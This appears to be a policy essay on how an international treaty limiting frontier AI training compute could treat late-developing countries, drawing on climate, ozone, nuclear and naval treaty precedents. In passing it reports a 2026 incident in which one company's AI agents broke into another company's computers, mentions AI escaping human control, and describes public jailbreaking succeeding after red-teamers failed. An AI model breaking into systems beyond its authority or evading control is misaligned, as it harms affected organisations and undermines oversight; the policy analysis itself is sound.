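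In both accounts, developing countries were divided. Some small islands and very poor countries wanted stronger language on fossil fuels, while the Arab and African groups opposed it. The 1992 lists had put all of them in the same category.

### The United States leaves again

President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States is also due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that the country sent no delegation to the annual conference for a second year and has stopped its funding for vulnerable countries. Some negotiators hope that a Democratic president would bring the United States back after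 the 2028 election.

The US withdrawals from Paris are also evidence about why the United States stayed out of Kyoto. Paris had met much of the Senate's complaint about Kyoto's exemption for developing countries, since China and India now had targets and the United States could choose its own. Yet when Trump first announced a withdrawal, in 2017, he still argued that the agreement was unfair because China could go on building coal plants and India expected aid. For a president who thinks cutting emissions is not worth the cost, any difference between countries' duties can serve as a reason to leave.

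Other countries did not follow the United States out of the Paris Agreement in large numbers. Membership demands little of a government that can set its own target, so one country's exit gives the others little reason to leave. The lost American money is harder to replace.

### Categories, payments and totals

A treaty that lists countries needs a way to change the list without the consent of every country that would lose by the change. Rich countries have pressed China and the Gulf states to share the duty to pay, but Annex II still leaves them out, though they do provide money voluntarily. *$102 Billion in Climate Finance Beyond the “Usual Suspects”* (Higgins 2026) describes finance from countries outside the traditional group of donors. The draft decision from Antalya recognised that capabilities and responsibilities "are evolving", but only on a voluntary basis, and the members never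 adopted it.

Sunstein suggests treating past and present emissions separately. Countries would pay into a fund according to their total past emissions, so the United States and Europe would pay most of it. A tax or limit would then apply to each country's current emissions, including China's. A country could therefore be owed money for past emissions and still have obligations for its current ones. A single list of countries cannot show both, and a list of AI powers would probably go out of date even faster than a climate list.

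Late payment also remains a political issue for years. The Antalya draft, written six years after the deadline for the $100 billion, proposed annual ministerial meetings on what rich countries had failed to do before 2020. It also tied stronger pledges from developing countries to "adequate, predictable and accessible" support. If a donor pays on time, under a definition that both sides accepted beforehand, other governments cannot use late payment as an excuse for delay.

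Self-chosen limits suit a problem in which every tonne of emissions avoided helps, because even a weak pledge from India or China is better than none. However, they cannot guarantee a limit on total emissions. Under Kyoto, the European Union set different national targets within a fixed total when its 15 members divided their joint cut of 8 per cent among themselves. Luxembourg agreed to cut by 28 per cent and Germany by 21 per cent, while Portugal could emit 27 per cent more. Those countries already shared courts, a budget and a common market. The climate convention's nearly 200 members have never agreed on such a division.

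## Why exemptions that worked for ozone may not work for frontier AI

Developing countries kept using CFCs for years after rich countries had stopped, yet the ozone layer is recovering. The delay did little damage because ozone loss depends on the total amount of gas in the air, and most exempt countries added little to it. Some AI risks may work differently. If one badly controlled system could harm the whole world, an exempt country with a single large cluster could do as much damage as a superpower.

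### Sums and weakest links

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global problems by how many countries have to help. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. With ozone and climate change, the result depends on countries' combined efforts, so it hardly matters if a few small countries do nothing. Jonathan Anomaly's 2009 review of the book gives the examples of Monaco and Montenegro, whose greenhouse gas emissions are too small to have a significant effect.

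Eradicating polio is harder, because the virus can spread again from any country where it still circulates. Barrett calls such problems "weakest links", since the result depends on the country that does the least, so the risk remains as long as any actor is unrestrained.

This gives poor countries unusual bargaining power. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and richer countries had good reason to help pay for vaccination there. But vaccination also protected Somalis, whereas a country that accepts a compute limit gives up something its own companies may want.

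Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a catastrophically dangerous AI built in any jurisdiction would threaten every country. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run the finished model, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The ozone layer can heal once countries stop releasing CFCs, but no government could recall a model that had spread. Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, estimate in their draft treaty that a deal between the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

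Even these drafters do not think every AI risk is like this. Scher and colleagues expect that humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-enabled wars and terrorist misuse, but they make an exception for systems that permanently take power from humans. A government that worries mainly about unemployment has much less reason to insist that the limit cover everyone.

### What a 2 per cent chance adds up to

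Suppose each unrestricted project to build much stronger AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a global disaster, though nobody has measured the real figure. If ten such projects are independent, the chance that all of them end safely is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent.

A treaty that stopped nine of the ten projects would reduce the risk to 2 per cent, so one exemption would weaken the limit but not undo it. The result changes if each project is more dangerous.

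| Assumed chance of disaster per project | Ten unrestricted projects | Nine stopped, one exempt | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 2% | 89% |
| 20% | 89% | 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 90% | 10% |

A single exemption would ruin the treaty only if unrestricted development almost always ended in disaster. If each exemption carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is still close to the sum of the individual risks. Economists call such in-between cases "weaker-link" problems, in which the smallest effort counts most but the other efforts still help (Arce and Sandler 2001, *Transnational public goods*).

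The important difference from ozone is that a small country's share of the risk from AI may not match its share of the chips. A country that used 1 per cent of the world's CFCs caused about 1 per cent of the damage, but a country with 1 per cent of the world's AI chips would add as much risk as any other if those chips were enough for one dangerous project.

The calculation assumes that the projects are independent, but real ones are not, because developers read the same papers, hire from the same companies and copy one another's mistakes. Shared flaws make the total risk smaller but an exemption more damaging. If all ten projects had the same hidden flaw, they would all fail or all succeed, and the total risk would be only 2 per cent. But stopping nine and exempting the tenth would not reduce that risk, because the tenth would still carry all of it.

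The model also gives every project the same chance of disaster, but a late developer might have fewer safety researchers than an incumbent, or might take more care because it had no rival close behind. The model also leaves out defence, although one developer's AI might help contain another's.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole view. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt, and they argue that concentrating control of it would make societies more fragile. They would focus on defences such as better computer security. If they are right, another large project in Brazil would mainly add competition. The breakout of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives some support to both sides, since one company's systems broke into another company's computers but the harm was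 far from global.

Part of the disagreement is about whether AI could speed up its own improvement without more chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled this and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations, but warned that the figure is not a probability. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would hold back an exempt country with few chips more than they would an incumbent.

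### The case for exempting countries that are far behind

Exempting countries that are still building AI capacity might do no harm at present. The chips in India's national mission would have to run for more than two years to reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, and most African countries have no large training programme, so an exemption would not permit any dangerous run. It would spare their governments the registers and inspections, and it might win over countries that object to rules written by others.

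The gap between late developers and the frontier is also widening. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, and few national budgets can keep up. A negotiator could reasonably say that the treaty should deal with late developers when they get close.

But the limit itself would end that growth. Once incumbents stopped at the limit, exempt countries could catch up and pass them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a hypothetical country outside an agreement that is well behind until it acquires the chips for a training run at the limit, which would bring it roughly level with the leading members. The fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A country that appeared to pose no risk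 at one annual review could therefore have a frontier facility by the next.

A treaty could lift the exemption when a country began to build. Inspectors would then have to watch exempt countries closely, which would remove much of the administrative relief. It would also mean telling a government that had already paid for its chips that it could no longer use them as planned.

### A FLOP buys more every year

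The ozone negotiators could work out how much harm their exemption could do at worst, because a kilogram of CFC did as much harm in 1999 as in 1989. But as AI training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability, so a compute allowance that is safe in the first year of a treaty may be dangerous in the fifth.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of this improvement into a central rate of 0.92 log points a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves about every nine months (0.69 ÷ 0.92 = 0.75 years) and falls a hundredfold in five years (4.6 ÷ 0.92 = 5). A result that takes 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would take 10^24 by the end of 2031.

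Other estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets out three that imply a halving every six to eight months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. It finds a halving every two or three months, depending on the averaging method. Barnett and the drafters of the strictest treaty also work at MIRI.

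| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | 10^26 FLOP becomes 10^24 in |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, slow end of range | 20 months | 11 years |
| Tadepalli, central | 9 months | 5 years |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 6–8 months | 3.3–4.4 years |
| Tadepalli, fast end of range | 4 months | 2.3 years |
| MIRI | 2–3 months | 1.1–1.6 years |

On the central estimate, the national programme with 10,000 H100s would need nearly ten months to match a 10^26 FLOP run today, but five years from now it would need only three days. By then, 1,000 H100s could do it in about a month. Those 1,000 chips would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price, and satellites could not reliably identify the building housing them.

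A ten-year grace period like the one for CFCs would be far worse. At the same rate, the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP run would fall almost ten thousandfold over the ten years, to about 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in under three weeks. An exemption that covered only a few national programmes at the start might therefore cover anyone with a server room by the end.

There is good reason to doubt that the trend will be so smooth. Tadepalli's central rate rests mainly on an estimate of the compute needed to run models, although the other three estimates concern training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a single change, the switch from an older design to the transformer, accounted for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale. Progress that depends on a few leaps could stall for years. The study also found much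 smaller gains in very small training runs, so a late developer might benefit less than an incumbent. However, a run of 10^24 FLOP is far larger than the runs where the difference was greatest.

A limit would also slow the trend, because nobody could test new methods in the largest runs. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would also need restrictions on research, but expects them to be hard to verify.

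Even if the trend continues only at the slow end of its range, the compute ceiling has to come down for everyone. An exempt country would then gain twice, because its chips would achieve more each year while the treaty allowed its competitors less compute.

### Companies could move to exempt countries

Incumbents could also use the exemption. Suppose a treaty set a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP but exempted Saudi Arabia, which the climate convention's lists also leave out. The 35,000 GB300 chips that Washington has approved for a Saudi company could reach that ceiling in about six weeks if they worked as one cluster. An American company that could not carry out a run in Texas could rent the cluster and do the run in Saudi Arabia.

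No compute limit exists, so nobody knows how many companies would try to avoid one by training abroad. Shipowners have long registered their vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly because the rules there were less strict. Moving one training run would be even easier for an AI company, because its engineers could work remotely and send the trained model back over the internet. Barnett puts the parameters of the leading open models at about a terabyte, which takes 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection.

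A country such as the United States could forbid its companies to exceed the ceiling anywhere in the world, which would stop the simplest form of relocation. But a company could still license its methods to a local partner, and its researchers could resign and join that partner. Barnett similarly worries that research bans would fail if scientists moved to countries that are hard to monitor.

The ozone treaty confined developing countries' extra CFC use to their "basic domestic needs". An AI treaty could similarly exempt only locally owned projects that serve local users. That condition would be difficult to check, because a Saudi-owned company might depend on American chips, Chinese software and foreign staff. Anyone could also use its model over the internet, whereas customs officers can turn back a shipment of refrigerators that contain CFCs.

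The late developer might gain little from hosting a foreign company. It would earn money from electricity and rent, but the company would keep the model. The exemption, which was meant to help countries catch up, would then let incumbents avoid the limits that apply to them.

A separate, higher ceiling for exempt countries would limit the damage from exemptions, much as the allowance of 0.3 kilograms per person did for CFCs. But if training at the higher ceiling is safe, incumbents could reasonably ask for the same permission. If it is dangerous, late developers would be free to cause the disaster that the treaty exists to prevent. Since nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, negotiators might let late developers use part of the safety margin. They would be accepting some extra risk to get more signatures, which they could defend only if the number of exempt projects stayed small.

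### A nearly universal treaty with two classes of members

The alternative is to bind every country, but not all on the same terms. The best-known precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 members.

The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily and at places they choose. A freeze on AI training would divide companies in a similar way.

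The countries without weapons got two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to sharing it. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. A member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

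India helped negotiate the treaty but refused to sign it. Its diplomats had wanted the five nuclear powers to stop adding to their arsenals at the same time as other countries gave up the option of starting one. Indian politicians later called the result "nuclear apartheid". India also had a pressing security reason to refuse. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China had tested its first bomb two years later. Indian envoys sought protection from the existing nuclear powers but got no firm guarantee. Because India had both reasons, it is hard to say whether it would still have refused if it had felt safe.

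India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear suppliers then tightened their rules and largely stopped trading with India. In 2008 they made an exception and resumed civilian trade, although India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Indian official considering a compute limit could conclude that a country that refuses will face trade restrictions for a few decades, but that suppliers will eventually lift them if the country is big enough.

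The Indian objection would apply with full force to a compute freeze, but it would be weaker against an early limit or a rollback.

### The permanent extension and the 2026 conference

The NPT initially ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it permanently or for fixed periods. Countries without nuclear weapons had more leverage then than before or since. Indonesia and several others preferred fixed periods, which would have forced the five nuclear-weapon states to show progress on disarmament before each renewal. More than 100 countries sponsored a permanent extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote.

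In exchange, the members agreed to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, start talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty was finished on time but is still not in force. The talks on bomb material have never got going. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) notes that the dispute over the Middle East ended the 2015 review conference without agreement. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mainly because of American and Russian decisions.

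A country that fears its neighbours might build a bomb has good reason to want the ban to be permanent, so the five nuclear-weapon states did not simply trick everyone else. But the other members gave up the chance to let the treaty lapse in return for promises that nobody could enforce.

An early draft at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in April and May 2026 included the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a later draft dropped or weakened that language, along with criticism of countries that were modernising their arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their weapons, although they disagreed on almost everything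 else. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, South Africa and two other countries later complained that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility.

The conference failed over Iran, not over this dispute. The final draft contained a line that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on criticism of Iran, and Iran refused to accept it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015 and 2022 also deadlocked over a single regional issue. Three failures in a row are therefore weaker evidence of a revolt against inequality than they first appear. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that members remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

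Late developers may take more notice of what happened to Iran under the nuclear treaty. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, then attacked nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also provides for disrupting dangerous AI development if necessary. A government could fear that a compute treaty would be enforced with military attacks on Iran or Pakistan but only with written complaints to the United States.

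### Why most countries joined anyway

North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It did so in 2003, and some members do not accept that the withdrawal was valid. The treaty's wide acceptance has three possible explanations, which would have different consequences for AI.

Many countries gained security from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave up little, because they could not have built a bomb for decades and the treaty made it less likely that a neighbour would. Ireland, a neutral country without nuclear ambitions, first pressed for such an agreement at the UN in 1958. Argentina and Brazil had more to give up because each had a serious nuclear programme. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after they had ended their rivalry and begun to inspect each other's sites.

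Alliances explain why West Germany, Japan and South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though they had the industry to consider building a bomb. All three relied on American protection. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to give up a secret weapons programme. Yet Sweden joined without a formal guarantee, and France built its own weapons despite having American protection.

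The exchange of promises explains less, since India's civilian nuclear programme survived outside the treaty and members stayed even though the five nuclear powers kept their weapons. But the promises still mattered. Japan and West Germany cared a great deal about their civilian nuclear industries, and a government could more easily defend the treaty at home by pointing to something the nuclear powers had promised. Broken promises have also made members less willing to accept new duties.

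Most members therefore probably joined the NPT for security, with alliances deciding the matter for several of the countries that could have built a bomb. That is encouraging for a compute limit only if governments believe frontier AI is dangerous. Finke argues that NPT members accepted intrusive inspections because they thought nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, but cites as evidence what President John F. Kennedy said and believed. In 2026, far fewer governments have expressed that kind of fear about a training run.

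Late developers would also find the inequality of a freeze harder to accept than that of the NPT, because a freeze would put them at a commercial disadvantage that the NPT never imposed. An American frontier model might take customers from Indian companies every day, which the American nuclear arsenal does not do.

Even a compute treaty that worked as well as the NPT might not work well enough. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 might have them within a decade or so. If 25 countries each ran one AI project with an independent 2 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk would be 40 per cent. Keeping the number to nine would be a real achievement, but the risk would still be 17 per cent, which few people would call safe.

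### What can differ if the ceiling cannot

If AI risk is close to a weakest-link risk, a treaty can treat countries differently as long as this doesn't let anyone carry out a training run that it forbids elsewhere. For example, India could pay nothing for inspectors and the United States a great deal without making a dangerous run more likely. Inspectors can also start with the incumbents.

Whether late developers can safely be given extra time to register their chips depends on the compute ceiling. A country with 1,000 unregistered H100s would need about 80 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so an extra year would do no harm. But the same cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Under a ceiling that low, even a short delay in registration would exempt the country from the limit itself, so richer members would do better to send staff and money to help every country meet the same deadline.

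A treaty can also favour late developers by placing stricter duties on incumbents, without exempting late developers from anything. American and Chinese companies could face a lower ceiling than everyone else for a time, or be the first required to stop using their largest models. The higher ceiling would still have to be safe for any country to reach. Unlike a grace period for late developers, this would narrow the gap without adding a dangerous project. However, the American and Chinese governments, which would have to lead the treaty, would also give up the most.

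## How the limit itself could be written

Even if a treaty sets the same limit for every country, its other terms could make it easy or hard for a late developer to sign. Drafters also have to decide what the limit covers, who stops first, how long it lasts, who can change it and who checks compliance.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from September 2026 in which several governments outside the frontier hinted at what they would want. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI but said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance at all, so better drafting would probably not persuade Argentina to accept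 a limit.

### A narrow core

A treaty could bind countries only on the most extreme risks. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, July 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes binding rules on only two dangers: that the most capable systems escape human control, and that people use them to cause biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would also cooperate voluntarily, such as through shared tests and a common format for reporting incidents. Each country would keep full control of its data policy, content rules and industrial strategy.

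The limit could be based on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra standards only for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, and left other banks to national regulators. They chose those banks by size and a judgement of how complex, interconnected and hard to replace each one was. Stauffacher would similarly choose AI systems by training compute of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP combined with abilities well beyond the previous state of the art.

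This design appeals to a late developer because it would require almost nothing at first. The first list of global systemically important banks, in 2011, had 29 names, none of them Indian, Brazilian or African. India's national mission could likewise train models for years without coming under the binding core.

Requiring both the compute test and the abilities test reduces safety, because a developer can demonstrate a model's abilities only after training it. Regulators would therefore identify a dangerous model once it already existed. They could avoid this by using compute alone to decide which training runs to inspect, and abilities to decide what happens next. The paper also does not specify what developers above the line would have to do, so it mainly describes the scope of a limit.

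The comparison with banks is also weaker because a small bank's failure usually does limited damage, whereas a model below the compute threshold may in a few years be as capable as one above it today. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's scientific panel on AI review the threshold on a fixed schedule. Including military misuse would please Pakistan, but that is also the subject on which the major powers are least likely to accept binding rules.

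### The height of the ceiling

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared specify no threshold.

Countries would find it easy to sign a treaty with a compute ceiling too high to restrict their national programmes, but the ceiling would have to fall as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level. If the ceiling fell at the same rate, it would soon restrict the example programme with 10,000 H100s.

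| Years after the treaty starts | Time to reach a ceiling that began at 10^27 FLOP | Time to reach a ceiling that began at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 10 months |
| 2 | 11 months | 32 days |
| 4 | 36 days | 4 days |

A government that signed because 10^27 looked out of reach would find the limit restricting its 100-day training runs after about three years, so it would have reason to care about the timetable as much as the starting number. The treaty could include a published timetable and require a new vote to set the limit lower than scheduled. A fixed timetable could fall behind, though, because progress can jump. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer design alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or two years' progress at once.

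Some proposals allow training above a compute limit, but only in a shared laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge, in which a joint laboratory would do all training above 10^23 FLOP and nobody could exceed 2.5×10^25 FLOP. Indian or Brazilian researchers could work there on models their own countries may not build. But the most dangerous work would be concentrated in one place, and governments would have to agree on who hosts the laboratory and who may use the results.

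### Who stops first

Neither the United States nor China is likely to stop alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would support a complete pause only under a verifiable global agreement that includes China, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026). This condition still allows the two countries to stop together before other countries have to do much.

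Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, suggests how a limit might begin. Independent evaluators would work inside frontier companies, with access to their training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on capabilities that trigger more testing or a temporary, verifiable pause.

Scher and colleagues describe a path on which the United States and China would test the inspection methods on each other before other countries joined. They also mention registering chips at the largest data centres first. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100s would register in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. The rule would name no country, but American and Chinese companies would do most of the early registering, and a university in Nairobi with 24 chips would register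 last.

The drafters worry that this gives states more time to hide chips, which matters much more under a low ceiling than a high one.

Under a stricter version, everyone else's duties would begin only after inspectors confirmed that the two incumbents had stopped. This would directly answer Dar's complaint about gatekeeping, but it could stall the treaty indefinitely. The nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and 30 years after it opened for signature, the United States and China are among those that have not ratified it. A compute treaty with the same kind of clause would need a fallback date.

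### Models already above the line

A limit on new training lets incumbents keep their best models unless it also covers existing ones. Governments have given up existing weapons before. Scher and colleagues defend a ceiling below the size of existing models by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships each power had to scrap. However, their own draft leaves existing models in service.

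A compute treaty could list models in the same way and set a date for retiring each one. Inspectors could check whether registered data centres still run a retired model for millions of customers. They could not prove that a company had deleted every copy, whereas a navy can prove that it has scrapped a ship. A hidden copy on a few chips would still be dangerous, but it would give its owner little commercial lead.

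Choosing which models to list would cause trouble. Nobody can recall an open model from the hospitals and ministries that have downloaded it, so the list might cover only closed ones. That would suit countries still building AI capacity, but American companies sell mostly closed models and could fairly complain that the rule favoured their Chinese competitors.

### When the limit ends

Finke compares possible relaxation conditions, the events or findings that would raise or end a limit. A good condition has to be accurate, meaning it is met only when the risk has fallen. It should also be easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second.

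| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
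| Members agree on the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

No condition for relaxing the limit meets every criterion. For example, a country that wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause incidents, and a country that had to join a global project before the limit could be relaxed could block relaxation by staying out.

The most accurate condition is an expert finding that safety research has progressed enough, but someone has to choose which question the experts answer. They could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, though a government more worried about unemployment might reject their answer. They could instead answer a narrower question, such as whether attackers can make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none got harmful answers to all ten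 test requests. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke therefore recommends starting with a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end.

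A member could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement catching up by building a frontier data centre, which can take as little as four months. Members that gave notice when construction began could resume training at about the time the data centre opened, and so "stay ahead of the non-signatory". The notice period is fairly short, near the bottom quarter of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. If there were no such country, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

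The recommendation assumes that NATO members and China have signed, so the country catching up could be India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia. An Indian official might notice that the clause is meant to protect the members' lead over countries like India, and that India would still be at some disadvantage if it joined. Four months' notice is much more useful to a company with 290,000 H100s than to a programme with 10,000. The company could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in the following 100 days, while the programme would need eight years.

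### How an end date looks from behind

An incumbent that fears its rivals finds an open-ended limit reassuring and an end date risky. A late developer may prefer an end date, because a freeze without one could keep it behind indefinitely, and the other members would not need its consent again. With an end date, it could bargain when the members decide whether to renew the limit.

But if the limit ends outright, the country may be worse off. Under an early limit of 10^26 FLOP, the programme with 10,000 chips could train a model as large as anyone else's. Once the limit ended, the company with 290,000 chips could train one 29 times as large in the same time. A late developer would do better with a vote on renewal, followed by a ceiling that rises in steps. Finke also envisages gradual increases. Each step would have to be safe for everyone, which makes the process slower for incumbents with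 unused chips.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military attack if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms would discourage countries from rushing to build dangerous AI. On paper they are the same for every member, but it is hard to imagine anyone making the United States comply.

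The naval treaty shows a risk of unequal limits. It allowed Japan three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later. Japan's military leaders had other reasons for wanting a larger navy, but the ratio had long been a grievance.

### Who can change the rule

The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as Jahangir and Hendrix report. The draft by Scher and colleagues falls far short of that. It sets no criteria for joining the United States and China on the executive council, and the drafters expect governments to negotiate further seats according to their bargaining strength.

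The council decides by consensus, and each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries may join a debate if the council invites them. They may suggest amendments, which the council can ignore. Every three years the council must invite all members to a review conference, but only the council can amend the agreement.

The two-majority vote that ozone treaty members adopted in 1990 along with the fund would change less for the incumbents than they might fear. Suppose the United States and China formed one group, 150 late developers formed the other, and every decision needed a majority of each. Both countries would keep a veto, because a majority of two is two. They would lose only the power to act unless at least 76 late developers agreed.

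India might still be unhappy, because those 76 could all be countries without a large training programme. Giving extra votes to countries with more chips would help India, but it would recreate within the group the inequality the vote was meant to correct.

Broad voting is also slow. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, delaying a cut in the ceiling by a year has the same effect as tripling the ceiling. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes the same choice for AI summits, between universal membership and a smaller group that can reach concrete results.

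Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the ceiling immediately in urgent cases, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A treaty could keep this power and let the whole membership decide by a majority in each group, perhaps within 90 days. But one group could then let a necessary cut lapse to extract money or some other concession. Keeping the cut in force until both groups voted to cancel it would be safer, but it would give late developers less protection against a ceiling that incumbents had lowered for their own benefit.

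Scholefield and colleagues propose giving a network of national AI safety institutes the power to pause development. The network could act faster than a conference of 190 governments. But the seven institutes they listed in early 2025 were all in rich countries or the EU, so the network would need new members before it could represent countries still building AI capacity.

### Who carries out the inspections

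Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Indian laboratory planning a training run of 10^23 FLOP would have to report all its training code and data, then wait for approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom could refuse. The United States and China would inspect each other on the same terms, but no Indian inspector would have a right to approve an American run. A fairer rule could add an inspector from a third country, chosen by lot, to every team. This would reduce safety only slightly if the inspectors were competent, although companies would worry about more people seeing their secrets.

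Governments could reduce the number of visits by building checks into chips, but these checks can also be used to control the chips. *Governing Computational Infrastructure for Strong and Just AI Economies*, a 2024 brief by the Indian group IT for Change for the G20's network of think tanks, argues against remote control of hardware "without consensus". It warns that foreign governments could spy on a country's computing or switch off its AI systems, and that countries would waste money building separate chip industries to avoid this. It also warns that governments would gain too much power over individuals' computing.

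The T20 Brasil brief allows an exception for remote controls that countries agree to for narrow, high-risk activities, such as developing lethal autonomous weapons. Training above a very high compute ceiling might also qualify, if countries still building AI capacity had agreed to the rule. Controls that a few chip-exporting countries imposed on their customers would not qualify.

Opinion in developing countries varies. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for hardware checks over restrictions on open models, under an international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also gives a reason to doubt that export controls are enough on their own. By December 2025, American authorities had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. That sum would buy about 5,000 H100s,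 enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under six days.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an open-source mechanism that every party could examine, which partly addresses the fear of hidden switches. The mechanism could verify that a chip's owner was keeping to the agreement without revealing the owner's secrets, and automatic enforcement would be optional. A late developer could therefore accept verification but refuse automatic enforcement, though the mechanism could then only report a forbidden run, not stop it.

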